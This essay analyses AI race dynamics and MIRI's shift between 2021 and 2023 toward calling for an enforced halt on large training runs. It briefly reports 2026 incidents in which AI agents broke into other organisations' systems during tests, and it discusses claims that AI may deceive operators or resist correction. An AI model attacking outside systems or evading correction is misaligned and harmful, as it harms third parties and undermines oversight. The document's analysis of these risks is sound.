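### The argument for releasing models gradually

OpenAI's February 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argued that keeping models private is not the safest course. It said that releasing successively stronger systems lets people learn what AI does and write sensible rules while mistakes still do little harm, and that theory alone can't do this because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from studying its most capable models. It hoped that frequent, smaller steps would leave fewer situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right.

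If this is correct, the release of ChatGPT was not a failure of coordination, because a joint decision by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep their chatbots private would have left the public ignorant of what was coming. Events in the spring of 2023 give the argument some support. Members of the European Parliament were debating how to respond to powerful AI within weeks of the pause letter, and it is hard to imagine them having a similar debate about a model that only Anthropic's staff had used.

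OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a later version of this argument. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, which was much weaker than later models, because it feared malicious use. It now thinks such caution would make sense if AGI were going to arrive in one sudden jump, but that if AI improves steadily, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one.

The value of gradual release therefore depends largely on whether the most dangerous step resembles the earlier ones. A developer can learn a great deal from a chatbot that insults its users, but it may learn little from a system that behaves well only because it is too weak to get away with misbehaving, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about. The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations during tests, create a more immediate problem, because society learns much less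 from gradual release about models still inside the laboratory than about those it is using.

The argument also gives no reason to hurry, since adapting to ChatGPT did not require launching it within two weeks. OpenAI expected that laboratories would have to slow down together "at critical junctures", and it named an unsafe race as one of the downsides that could make it change its plans. It never explained how it would recognise such a juncture while competing to launch first.

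### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the governance of advanced AI, disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to AGI. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's longer-term development goals. His 2025 article in The Wire China describes a race among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a superintelligence race with China "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

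He disputes the claim that America has to race because China is, which people often use to argue that a pause is impossible. He doesn't deny that the companies are racing each other.

The claim could become true because people believe it. In an assurance game, a government that wrongly expects its rival to build will build. The rival sees this and then has good reason to build too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the claim is widely believed. Belief would not have this effect in an ordinary arms race, where each side builds regardless of what it believes about the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore matters most if governments would be willing to hold back together.

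Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives more of the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. American companies and investors have used the race with China to oppose regulation. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

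Government policy also uses the language of a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that the White House named its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for removing barriers to innovation. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's complaint, but it is what one would expect if the argument is right.

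The argument is weaker on what Chinese companies want. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they hope to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues cite an American think tank, which noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so China could quickly become a serious competitor if its government changed its mind. Ó hÉigeartaigh had himself conceded in a 2018 paper with Cave, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that the rhetoric about an AI race also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

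If the Reuters account of November 2022 is right, OpenAI hurried to beat a competitor that was in fact holding its product back. This may be the best example of his mechanism, and it doesn't involve China.

### How much a race over chatbots can prove

The chatbot race is only modest evidence that AI developers will not hold back even over systems they believe to be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that someone was 70% confident of that claim before the race. If the claim is true, a race over chatbots was almost bound to happen, with perhaps a 95% chance. If it is false, a race was still fairly likely, say 60%, because a company that would hold back a dangerous system may see no reason to hold back a harmless one. On these numbers, the race should raise the person's confidence from 70% to about 79%.

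In a set of 1,000 imagined worlds, the claim is true in 700, and 665 of those have a chatbot race. It is false in the other 300, and 180 of those have one. The claim is therefore true in 665 of the 845 worlds with a race, so seeing the race should raise this person's confidence from 70% to about 79%.

That is a reasonable change in confidence, but far from proof. For the race to raise confidence to 95%, it would have to have been no more than about 12% likely if the claim were false. That figure seems too low, because companies that would be careful with a dangerous system could still have competed over a chatbot that made arithmetic mistakes.

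The companies' decisions to join the race had a common cause, so each company after the first adds much less evidence that coordination had failed. Google declared its code red because of ChatGPT, and most of the start-ups that followed saw the same success and the same market. Counting five companies as independent evidence of equal strength would raise confidence to 96%, which is too high.

The numbers change if the developers believe the system could do serious harm. A company that would restrain itself over dangerous systems is, by definition, unlikely to race with one. If the chance of a race were 10% when the claim is false, and everything else stayed the same, seeing a race would raise confidence in the claim from 70% to about 96%. A race over GPT-4 falls between these two cases, since OpenAI had looked for dangerous abilities and found little to worry about.

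The events of 2026 are a much closer test. After their models broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, even though the most valuable products in the industry's history were at stake. They announced their pauses where rivals could see them. Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to.

These decisions count against the claim as worded. Suppose pauses like these were 80% likely if the claim is false and 30% likely if it is true, since a company whose models have attacked outsiders would still have lawyers and customers to satisfy. Someone who was 79% confident in the claim after the chatbot race should now be about 58% confident, which is lower than where they started.

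A pessimist can reply that nobody doubted a laboratory would stop for two weeks to fix its own safeguards, and that the real claim is that developers won't hold back for as long as safety requires while their rivals carry on. This is a better claim, and brief pauses are hardly evidence for or against it, because they are about equally likely whether it is true or false. Other events of 2026 support it somewhat. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and OpenAI did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's in November. But those six weeks are not over, and no laboratory has yet said that it would stop for a year if the others did.

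OpenAI also stopped only after its agents had done some damage, which would be too late on a first critical try.

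## MIRI's path to calling for a shutdown, 2021 to 2023

Shortly before 2021, MIRI admitted that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2021 it had still not turned to governments, and Yudkowsky was advising researchers and laboratories, mainly to keep their discoveries quiet. By the end of March 2023, he was calling in *TIME* magazine for a worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrikes as a last resort.

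### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay whose title announced a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He thought survival was so unlikely that doubling the chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%", but gave no more exact figure.

He suggested that people stop setting their hearts on survival and try to earn "dignity", which he defined, half seriously, as humanity's log odds of surviving. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one point. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% earns one point, and so does raising it from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Someone who believes that humanity's chance is very low can therefore still see a purpose in work that almost certainly won't be enough.

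Yudkowsky's practical advice was fairly conservative. He said people should keep working at a pace they could bear, tell the truth about the odds, and not break ethical rules for a scheme that would probably fail anyway. He warned most strongly against assuming bad news away. If a plan needs three convenient assumptions, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being true, there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the world is the one it was made for. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because something was unexpectedly easy and people who had stayed realistic were ready to use it.

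Yudkowsky had little to say about governments. He imagined a researcher at DeepMind finding signs that a model was planning to deceive its operators, and managers carrying on because the signs were ambiguous and rival projects were close behind. He wrote that it would be more dignified if DeepMind and Anthropic did back off, but that this would gain only a year or so. When a commenter said policy had a better than even chance of working if people tried it seriously, he suggested starting with what he considered a much easier problem, getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

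At the end of the essay, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, "or rather" a preview of what he might have to say later. A comment that he and Soares both endorsed identified only the title and this reply as jokes. MIRI had not adopted a strategy by the name in the title, so the essay was not an announcement of its policy. But the date is a poor reason to doubt that Yudkowsky believed humanity was probably doomed, since he repeated that view in earnest ten months later.

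The essay *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument but rejected the slogan as demotivating. *Success without dignity* disputed the odds themselves, arguing that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the curve, so every improvement helps. Yudkowsky and his critics agreed that people should try to raise the odds and disagreed mostly about how much good this would do and how to stay motivated.

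In June 2022, MIRI still placed what hope it had in a technical route, an aligned AI that would carry out the pivotal act Yudkowsky described in *AGI Ruin*.

### The Bankless interview

Yudkowsky presented this view to a new audience on 20 February 2023, in an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless titled *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The hosts had planned to finish by discussing how AI would affect cryptocurrency, but by then they no longer saw the point of doing so.

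Yudkowsky told the hosts that ChatGPT itself posed no danger. One host, Ryan Sean Adams, asked why everyone building AI couldn't agree to be very careful, given that the world had so far avoided destroying itself with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought AI was a much harder problem than nuclear weapons. He compared it to a world where people can make nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent. The piles of detergent produce more gold as they grow, until one reaches a size that nobody can calculate in advance and ignites the atmosphere. He thought scientists might persuade politicians to act if they could calculate that size and all got the same answer. Since they can't, he did not see how the world could reach a ban that included North Korea, or a treaty under which America and China would both attack Russia for building too large a computing cluster.

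He suspected that any hope would have to come from a technical solution, and said that people who hoped for a political one had not understood the technical problem. Asked what listeners should do, he said he had no good answer. He suggested that people with a talent for finding holes in secure systems might try alignment, and that everyone else should at least avoid making things worse. When the other host asked what he would do with godlike control over AI research for the rest of the decade, he said he would start by shutting down all the large GPU clusters. In February, then, he already thought a shutdown was desirable but didn't believe anyone could bring it about.

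Listeners posted a *Full Transcript* of the episode, and a technical rebuttal, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argued that alignment might not be so hard. Yudkowsky was more struck by what friends told him about people outside the AI industry, who tended to respond, on first hearing that AGI might cause extinction, that maybe nobody should build it. He did not say whether any of these people had heard the podcast. In an interview recorded the day after his *TIME* article appeared, he said he had assumed that the idea of not building AGI had no popular support, but that he might have been wrong and it seemed foolish not to even try saying it.

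### Why he did not sign the pause letter

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) appeared in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, the day the Future of Life Institute's letter requesting a six-month pause became news. In it, Yudkowsky explained why he had not signed the letter. He respected the people who had, and thought six months would be better than nothing, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

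Yudkowsky noted that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first work on AI to the models of 2023. He argued that making a superhuman AI safe, in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could "very reasonably take at least half that long", or at least thirty years. This is more an analogy than a forecast, since the time it took to make AI capable doesn't tell us how long it takes to make it safe. But to reject the open letter's six-month pause as inadequate, he only needed to show that the work would take much longer than six months. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, had conceded that the laws it wanted would also take much longer than that.

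An online commenter objected that researchers would learn almost nothing in thirty years without large models to study, because engineers normally find out what is wrong with a design when it fails. Another replied that governments would also need the time to work out how to test and monitor AI. Yudkowsky's article contains a different answer, that people will be unable to learn from failure on the first critical try and so would have to find some other way to learn before it.

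Yudkowsky cited Satya Nadella's boast about making Google dance as a sign that people were not taking the danger from AI seriously. He wrote that the chief executive of Microsoft would not talk like that "in a sane world", and that nobody was going to close the gap between how seriously people took the danger and how seriously they needed to in six months. The boast was about web search, and it is better evidence that Nadella did not believe the products he was selling were dangerous than of how Microsoft would handle a system it did believe to be dangerous. Someone who expected those products to lead to human extinction would hardly boast of having hurried a competitor.

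Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers expected a catastrophe, though more of them said so in private than in public, and that they kept working because others would carry on if they quit. He called on the rest of humanity to "help the industry solve its collective action problem". The reports from his friends suggested that outsiders might be willing to help. He wrote that these reports had given him "a tiny flash of hope", and that people who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear what solving the problem would take.

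### What he proposed

Yudkowsky wanted governments to do the following:

- Stop new large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, and shut down the large GPU clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- Set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower it over the years as algorithms become more efficient.
- Track every GPU sold, and make immediate international agreements so that the forbidden work does not move abroad.
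- Be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if a country outside the agreement builds one, and fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.

He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, as long as it never learned to talk or plan, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. He also wanted governments to say explicitly that they considered preventing extinction by AI more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

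He wanted the ceiling on computation to fall over time because a fixed one would stop fewer and fewer dangerous models as algorithms improved. A falling ceiling would become difficult to enforce over the decades he had in mind. If, for example, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a ceiling that started at 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below GPT-4's level, would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. It would then be around 10¹⁹ operations, which one good graphics card of 2023 could perform in a day or two. Inspectors would start by watching a few data centres and eventually have to watch home computers, unless governments also slowed research on algorithms.

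### The risk of war

Some readers mistakenly thought that Yudkowsky had recommended nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered on Twitter that he had not, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to be willing to attack a data centre with conventional weapons, and to accept the risk that the country under attack might retaliate with nuclear ones. He also argued that countries should say in advance what they would fight over, since he blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about this.

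Other critics accepted his wording and objected to the policy. jacquesthibs (2023) posted excerpts from the *TIME* article in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which started a long argument among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. David Mathers pointed out that bombing a country that never joined a treaty is not enforcement of the treaty. Daniel Eth compared the proposed treaty to the ban on biological weapons, which he thought might also lead to force against a country that had not signed but flagrantly ignored the rules. He expected governments to try diplomacy and sanctions first, and thought smaller countries might well give in before anyone used force.

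Yudkowsky agreed that most treaties bind only those who sign them, and called his proposal extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. A commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to attack but denied that this was a precedent, because the strike was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. The commenter added that countries had kept nuclear weapons from spreading as far as experts feared without ever agreeing to bomb everyone suspected of having a reactor. Participants in the discussion that jacquesthibs started added Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected nuclear site in Syria and noted that neither strike had led to war. Another participant replied that both targets were in countries without nuclear weapons and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. The two strikes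 are therefore some evidence that attacking a weak country need not lead to war, but they are almost no evidence about attacking a nuclear power.

Whether the risk would be worth taking depends on how dangerous the data centre is. If a strike had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would kill 100 million people on average. It would still save more lives than it took if the data centre would otherwise have more than a 1.25% chance of killing all eight billion people. Counting future generations would lower this threshold a lot. Yudkowsky would put the danger from a cluster big enough to train a superhuman AI far above 1.25%. One critic, who put the risk of ruin from AI at about 1%, wrote that the proposals were deranged at that level of risk but that everyone would support such a campaign if the risk were 50% or more.

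Another critic argued that a world united enough to enforce a ban would already have made extinction much less likely, which weakens the case for risking war. This is a good point about minor breaches, because if the limit is very low, a country could exceed it with a cluster that poses hardly any danger. Bombing that cluster would be much harder to justify than bombing one far above the limit.

### Whether anyone would agree to it

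Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. He wrote on Twitter that he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options, and that he expected everyone to die. Much later, when a reader described the *TIME* article as part of MIRI's turn to policy, he replied that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left."

He did defend the proposal against the charge that it was strictly impossible. He wrote that it would be impossible if every country had to sign voluntarily, but that a coalition of nuclear powers willing to attack data centres elsewhere could stop the training even if Russia refused to join. The threat of force lets the proposal work without the unanimity he had thought necessary in 2008, so a critic who would remove the airstrikes and keep the rest needs another way to deal with countries that refuse.

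The proposal came up at a White House press briefing within two days, though this does not show that anyone in government was considering it. One supporter of the article suggested a more modest step, an open letter in which governments and laboratories would promise to stop if enough of the others did. The pause letter had included no such conditional pledge.

### Whether it drove allies away

jacquesthibs feared that the proposal would fail and cost alignment researchers their credibility. He expected it to alienate people who took alignment seriously but also wanted to use AI to improve the world.

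Another participant, lilly, tested this by sending the article to four friends who had nothing to do with AI or effective altruism. Two concluded that AI development ought to slow down and the other two that it needed more safeguards, although two of the four found the tone overwrought or over the top. Four friends of one person are a tiny sample, and lilly did not report what they thought of the airstrikes. jacquesthibs was also worried about a different group, people who were already interested in alignment, many of whom worked with the AI companies.

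Brian Tomasik, also writing in the discussion, thought the anger of AI developers might not matter much, because they would have to comply if governments became alarmed enough to limit computing power. But he saw a danger in raising the alarm too early. If AI kept advancing for several years and nothing very bad happened, people might conclude the doomsayers had overreacted and ignore the next warning.

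A day after his first comment, jacquesthibs wrote that the article had drawn far more attention than he expected, and that he was beginning to see how it might lead to much more investment in alignment. One of his examples was that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter. Three years later, employees of the leading laboratories, presumably the kind of people he had feared the article would alienate, asked for the means to slow AI development. Any alienation was evidently not bad enough to prevent that request, though the request doesn't show that the article helped.

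### From an article to a draft treaty

The shutdown Yudkowsky called for in March 2023 was his own proposal. Weeks earlier, he had told Bankless that he was on something of a sabbatical. MIRI later said he had started its new wave of public outreach early that year.

In January 2024, MIRI formally changed its strategy, announcing that it would continue its research but would probably give policy and communications a higher priority. In April, in its first newsletter since July 2022, MIRI (2024) called "broad public communication and policy change" its new top priority and said it hoped governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. By then its staff were writing more, giving more interviews and advising policymakers.

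Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title condenses a claim Yudkowsky had made on Twitter while defending the *TIME* article, that if anyone anywhere built a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone would die. While raising funds that winter, a MIRI staff member said the organization had never tried anything like the book and its publicity campaign.

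In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the demand for a shutdown into a draft treaty. The draft adds restrictions on research that were not on Yudkowsky's 2023 list. These should make the agreement easier to enforce for decades, because the ceiling on computation can fall more slowly if algorithms improve more slowly. The draft is milder toward existing AI than Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, which called for shutting down all the large GPU clusters, many of which also run finished models for customers.

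## Whether coordination or technical difficulty did more to drive the call

In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why the institute was putting policy ahead of research. He wrote that the situation was dire primarily because people understood far too little about how to align AI systems smarter than themselves. He mentioned the difficulty of getting governments to agree on a halt only to explain why MIRI had not pursued one sooner.

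### MIRI's explanation

Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public response to its warnings in 2023 had made an agreement between governments look less impossible. Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's April newsletter that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about alignment and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about governments. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save anyone, but he backed it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

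On this account, pessimism about governments had delayed the call for a shutdown rather than prompting it, and MIRI began campaigning when that pessimism eased a little. The call did depend on pessimism about the laboratories, since someone who expects them to stop by themselves sees no need for an enforced halt. Bourgon said little about this and seems to have assumed they wouldn't stop.

He did list the events of 2023 that had changed minds at MIRI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which made them think that AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. The public and policymakers had reacted sensibly to Yudkowsky's podcast interview and his *TIME* article. Leading AI researchers had begun to speak about extinction, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement calling its prevention a global priority.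 Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that December. Stewart recounts that the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

Bourgon's list of surprises doesn't include the commercial race. This is only weak evidence that the race didn't matter to MIRI, because MIRI had never expected developers to hold back. MIRI's shock at the power of GPT-4 isn't evidence that the race mattered either. OpenAI was already preparing that model for release in August 2022, months before ChatGPT set off the rush, so MIRI would have been shocked even without the race.

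### How far to trust the explanation

Bourgon wrote nine months after the *TIME* article, when MIRI was hiring for its new work and hoped to hold its first fundraiser since 2019. Organisations tend to give tidier reasons for a decision afterwards than anyone had at the time, and a research institute whose research has failed needs another reason to exist. He also credited MIRI's own communications with part of the new hope, which reflects well on him as its chief executive.

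Bourgon didn't invent either reason in hindsight, though, because there is earlier evidence for both. MIRI acknowledged its failed research in December 2020, when it had no campaign to promote and nothing obvious to gain. Yudkowsky wrote in the *TIME* article that ordinary people's reactions had given him some hope.

His claim that technical hope had *declined* is harder to check. Yudkowsky had already put humanity's chance of survival close to zero in April 2022, though his colleagues may have had more hope. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one person who said 52. Bourgon gave no earlier poll for comparison, so nobody outside MIRI can tell how much GPT-4 had changed their views.

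If Yudkowsky's technical pessimism was already nearly complete, it can't explain why he called for a shutdown in March 2023 and not a year earlier. His view of what the public might accept changed in those months, and that explains the timing, though his technical pessimism was still the reason he wanted a shutdown.

People at MIRI also disagreed about what to do. Bourgon published a dissent from a colleague who wanted research to remain a large part of the institute's work, with more of it supporting regulation. The colleague wanted to reduce the same risk as the institute, but expected more from persuading laboratory managers and government scientists than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

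### The case for putting the race first

Both Bourgon and Stewart wrote that nobody would solve alignment *in time*, and a critic can use those two words to make a strong case that coordination did more to drive the call. Unlike an asteroid, AGI will arrive only if people build it. Alignment researchers have five years and not fifty only because other people are going to build AGI whether or not the researchers have finished.

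Yudkowsky's own writing supports the view that failed coordination did more than technical difficulty to drive the call. In *AGI Ruin* he accepted that people could work out how to align an AI if they had a century and unlimited retries. On that view, the problem is too hard only for people who are racing one another. GPT-4 was likewise alarming mainly because somebody was going to build its successors. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed a government ban rather than more research, which is the usual response to a technical problem. People ask for a ban when others won't stop doing something by themselves, which is a failure of coordination.

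Suppose, for illustration, that solving alignment could take anything up to 100 years, with every length of time equally likely. If competition between laboratories leaves five years for the work, the chance of finishing is 5%. An agreement that allows fifty years raises it to 50%. If the race continues but the problem is ten times easier, so that it takes ten years at most, five years of work also gives a 50% chance. Because the two changes have the same effect, the arithmetic gives no reason to call either coordination or technical difficulty the real cause.

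When an outcome has more than one cause, people usually blame the one they don't treat as normal. A fire needs a match and oxygen, and investigators blame the match because there is always oxygen. Yudkowsky treated competition between developers as normal when he remarked in 2021 that, relative to any plausible level of coordination, humanity had a technical problem. Someone who has spent a career negotiating arms treaties might well blame the competition instead.

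The critic's case seems somewhat too strong, partly because Yudkowsky asked for retries as well as years, and coordination would provide only the years. With more time, researchers could run many more experiments on weak systems, but they would still face a first critical try.

The other is that he and Soares no longer think the extra years would be enough for researchers like today's. Bourgon reported that both men believed people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to first find ways of making people smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. Yudkowsky has since confirmed that he wants a halt for this purpose and does not expect it to produce a clever theory.

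### A model of MIRI's choice

A small model helps to show how the two kinds of pessimism combine. Let *h* be the chance that governments enforce a halt, *s* the chance that researchers solve alignment under one, and *a* the chance that they solve it without one. If survival depends on solving alignment, its probability is

*h* · *s* + (1 − *h*) · *a*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *s* is 0.5, *a* is 0.05 and *h* is close to zero. An institute can spend a year's effort on research, which raises *a*, or on campaigning, which raises *h*. Because *h* is so low, an increase in *a* raises the chance of survival by nearly the same amount. An increase in *h* raises it by only 0.45 times as much, because a halt raises the chance of solving alignment from 5% to 50%.

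| What has changed | Research adds to *a* | Campaigning adds to *h* | Survival gained by research | Survival gained by campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 points | 0.02 points |
| Research looks less useful | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| Campaigning looks more useful | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 points | 0.23 points |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 points | 0.23 points |

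The gains are in percentage points. Research is the better choice in the first three rows, and campaigning is better only when both changes happen together. An institute in this position would turn to politics because it had lost hope in research and gained some hope in governments, much as Bourgon described. Since the switch requires both changes, neither can be said to have done more to cause it.

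The answer depends on the values chosen. With these figures for *s* and *a*, campaigning is the better choice whenever it adds more than about 2.2 times as much to *h* as research adds to *a*. If the public response had raised the campaigning gain to 0.015, that would have been enough to favor campaigning without any loss of hope in research. A fall in the research gain to 0.0002 would also have been enough on its own. Someone who knew MIRI's real estimates might therefore be able to name a single decisive cause, but MIRI has not published them.

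The value of *s* matters at least as much. If researchers would have only a 10% chance of solving alignment even under a halt, the halt gains very little, and research is the better option in all four rows. So the case for a temporary halt depends on some optimism about what researchers could do with the time. A permanent halt is the exception, because people could survive it without ever solving alignment.

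However, campaigning is just slightly more valuable if the outlook without a halt is hopeless rather than poor. Lowering *a* from 0.05 to zero raises the value of each bit of campaigning by only about a ninth. An institute that is pessimistic about the technical problem turns to politics mainly because its own research seems pointless.

Someone more optimistic about alignment might still want a halt. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and a halt would raise the chance to 0.9. The halt then adds 50 percentage points, slightly more than it does for the pessimist. But the model leaves out all the downsides of a halt, including the lost benefits of AI and the risk of a war to enforce it. These downsides should matter more to an optimist, who thinks the world has a fair chance without a halt.

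One critic of MIRI's change of strategy predicted that the institute would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. If that discouragement lowered *a* by 0.002 in the last row, most of the gain from campaigning would disappear, and research would again come out ahead.

The model has no separate variable for the race, whose effect is included in *a*, the gain from research. That gain may fall from 0.005 to 0.001 because alignment has turned out to be harder or because there is less time left to work on it. GPT-4 gave MIRI's staff reason to think they had less time. The model can therefore explain why MIRI changed its mind without answering the critic's question about what caused the loss of hope.

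### Christiano shares one pessimism

Another way to separate the two views is to look for people who held only one of them. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center comes fairly close. In June 2022 he replied to *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

Christiano agreed that not building powerful AI was a difficult policy problem, and that countries had often failed at that kind of coordination even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. He thought the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he had been evenly divided on whether humanity would rise to a large new challenge, and the response to COVID-19 had lowered his confidence.

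Christiano was much less gloomy about alignment. He wrote that society had put very little total effort into the problem, so nobody really knew how hard it was. MIRI had failed to find a formula for an AI that lets people correct it, but he considered this weak evidence that such an AI is unworkable, because MIRI would also fail at most problems that established sciences routinely solve. He expected AI systems to be useful for alignment research well before they became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment work. He conceded that this doesn't eliminate the problem, since AIs may fail where people have failed.

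AI Impacts' interview summary, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, helps explain the difference. Pessimists often point out that evolution shaped people to leave descendants, yet people developed goals of their own. Christiano was not very worried by this comparison because he thought that breeders, if they tried, could produce friendly, docile animals somewhat smarter than humans. He was also optimistic about several methods MIRI considered unpromising for checking and training AI systems, and he was not yet convinced that alignment had a fundamental difficulty.

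Christiano and Yudkowsky even disagreed about whether a given problem was technical or institutional. Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thought researchers could learn something useful from earlier failures. In his view, nothing forces developers to learn from them, because a company can build a profitable AI without solving alignment and then build a stronger one. He wrote that this "makes the institutional problem vastly harder" but does not affect the scientific problem as much. Yudkowsky had treated much the same fact as central to the technical problem. Any comparison of the two kinds of difficulty will therefore depend partly on how one classifies such problems.

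Christiano was fairly pessimistic about coordination but went on doing alignment research, which suggests that such pessimism was not enough to produce a call for a shutdown. But he was less pessimistic about politics than Yudkowsky. He thought traditional policy work was a better way to restrict powerful computers than a pivotal act, and he gave such a policy a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave survival. The two men therefore differed on both coordination and technical difficulty.

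Christiano had more hope than Yudkowsky that campaigning for a halt would work, so he should have been the more likely of the two to campaign for one. He didn't, and his greater optimism about alignment probably explains why. Yudkowsky was not calling for a shutdown in June 2022 either, which weakens the comparison.

### Eight researchers at DeepMind

That August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated all 43 claims in *AGI Ruin*. Victoria Krakovna, a team member and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which lists the claims that drew the most agreement, disagreement and controversy. Some of the eight also explained their ratings, and the table shows how many did so for the claims most relevant here.

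| Claim in *AGI Ruin* | The team's overall response | Commenters who agreed or mostly agreed | Unclear | Disagreed or mostly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Among the most controversial | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Building only weak systems is not enough | Among the most controversial | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A pivotal act is necessary | Among the most rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |
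| Alignment has to work on the first critical try | Not singled out | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Some problems first appear in dangerous settings | Among the most accepted | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers can't choose or verify a system's inner properties | Among the most controversial | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| An AI that plans towards goals naturally resists correction | Among the most accepted | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No plan that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | Among the most controversial | 0 | 0 | 2 |

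None of the four people who commented on cooperation agreed with Yudkowsky that it was impossible. One thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might buy time or even end the most dangerous period. Another called cooperation very hard and unlikely, but added that extreme things happen in politics when circumstances are extreme. Since the team counted this claim among its most controversial, some of the four who left no comment presumably agreed with him.

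The team was not optimistic about the technical problem. Of the 27 claims about the difficulty of alignment, it placed six among the most accepted, nine among the most controversial and only one among the most rejected. Two of the people who accepted the claim about the first critical try called it misleading, for the reason Christiano had given. Krakovna noted that her colleagues often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky stated it but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. She thought asking for two separate ratings would have been better.

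The published ratings don't show whether the same people doubted cooperation and despaired of alignment, because the team sorted the answers to each claim from agreement to disagreement, so no column represents one person's answers. Eight people from one team are also a small and unusual sample, since a researcher who thought alignment hopeless and a halt achievable would have had good reason not to work at DeepMind.

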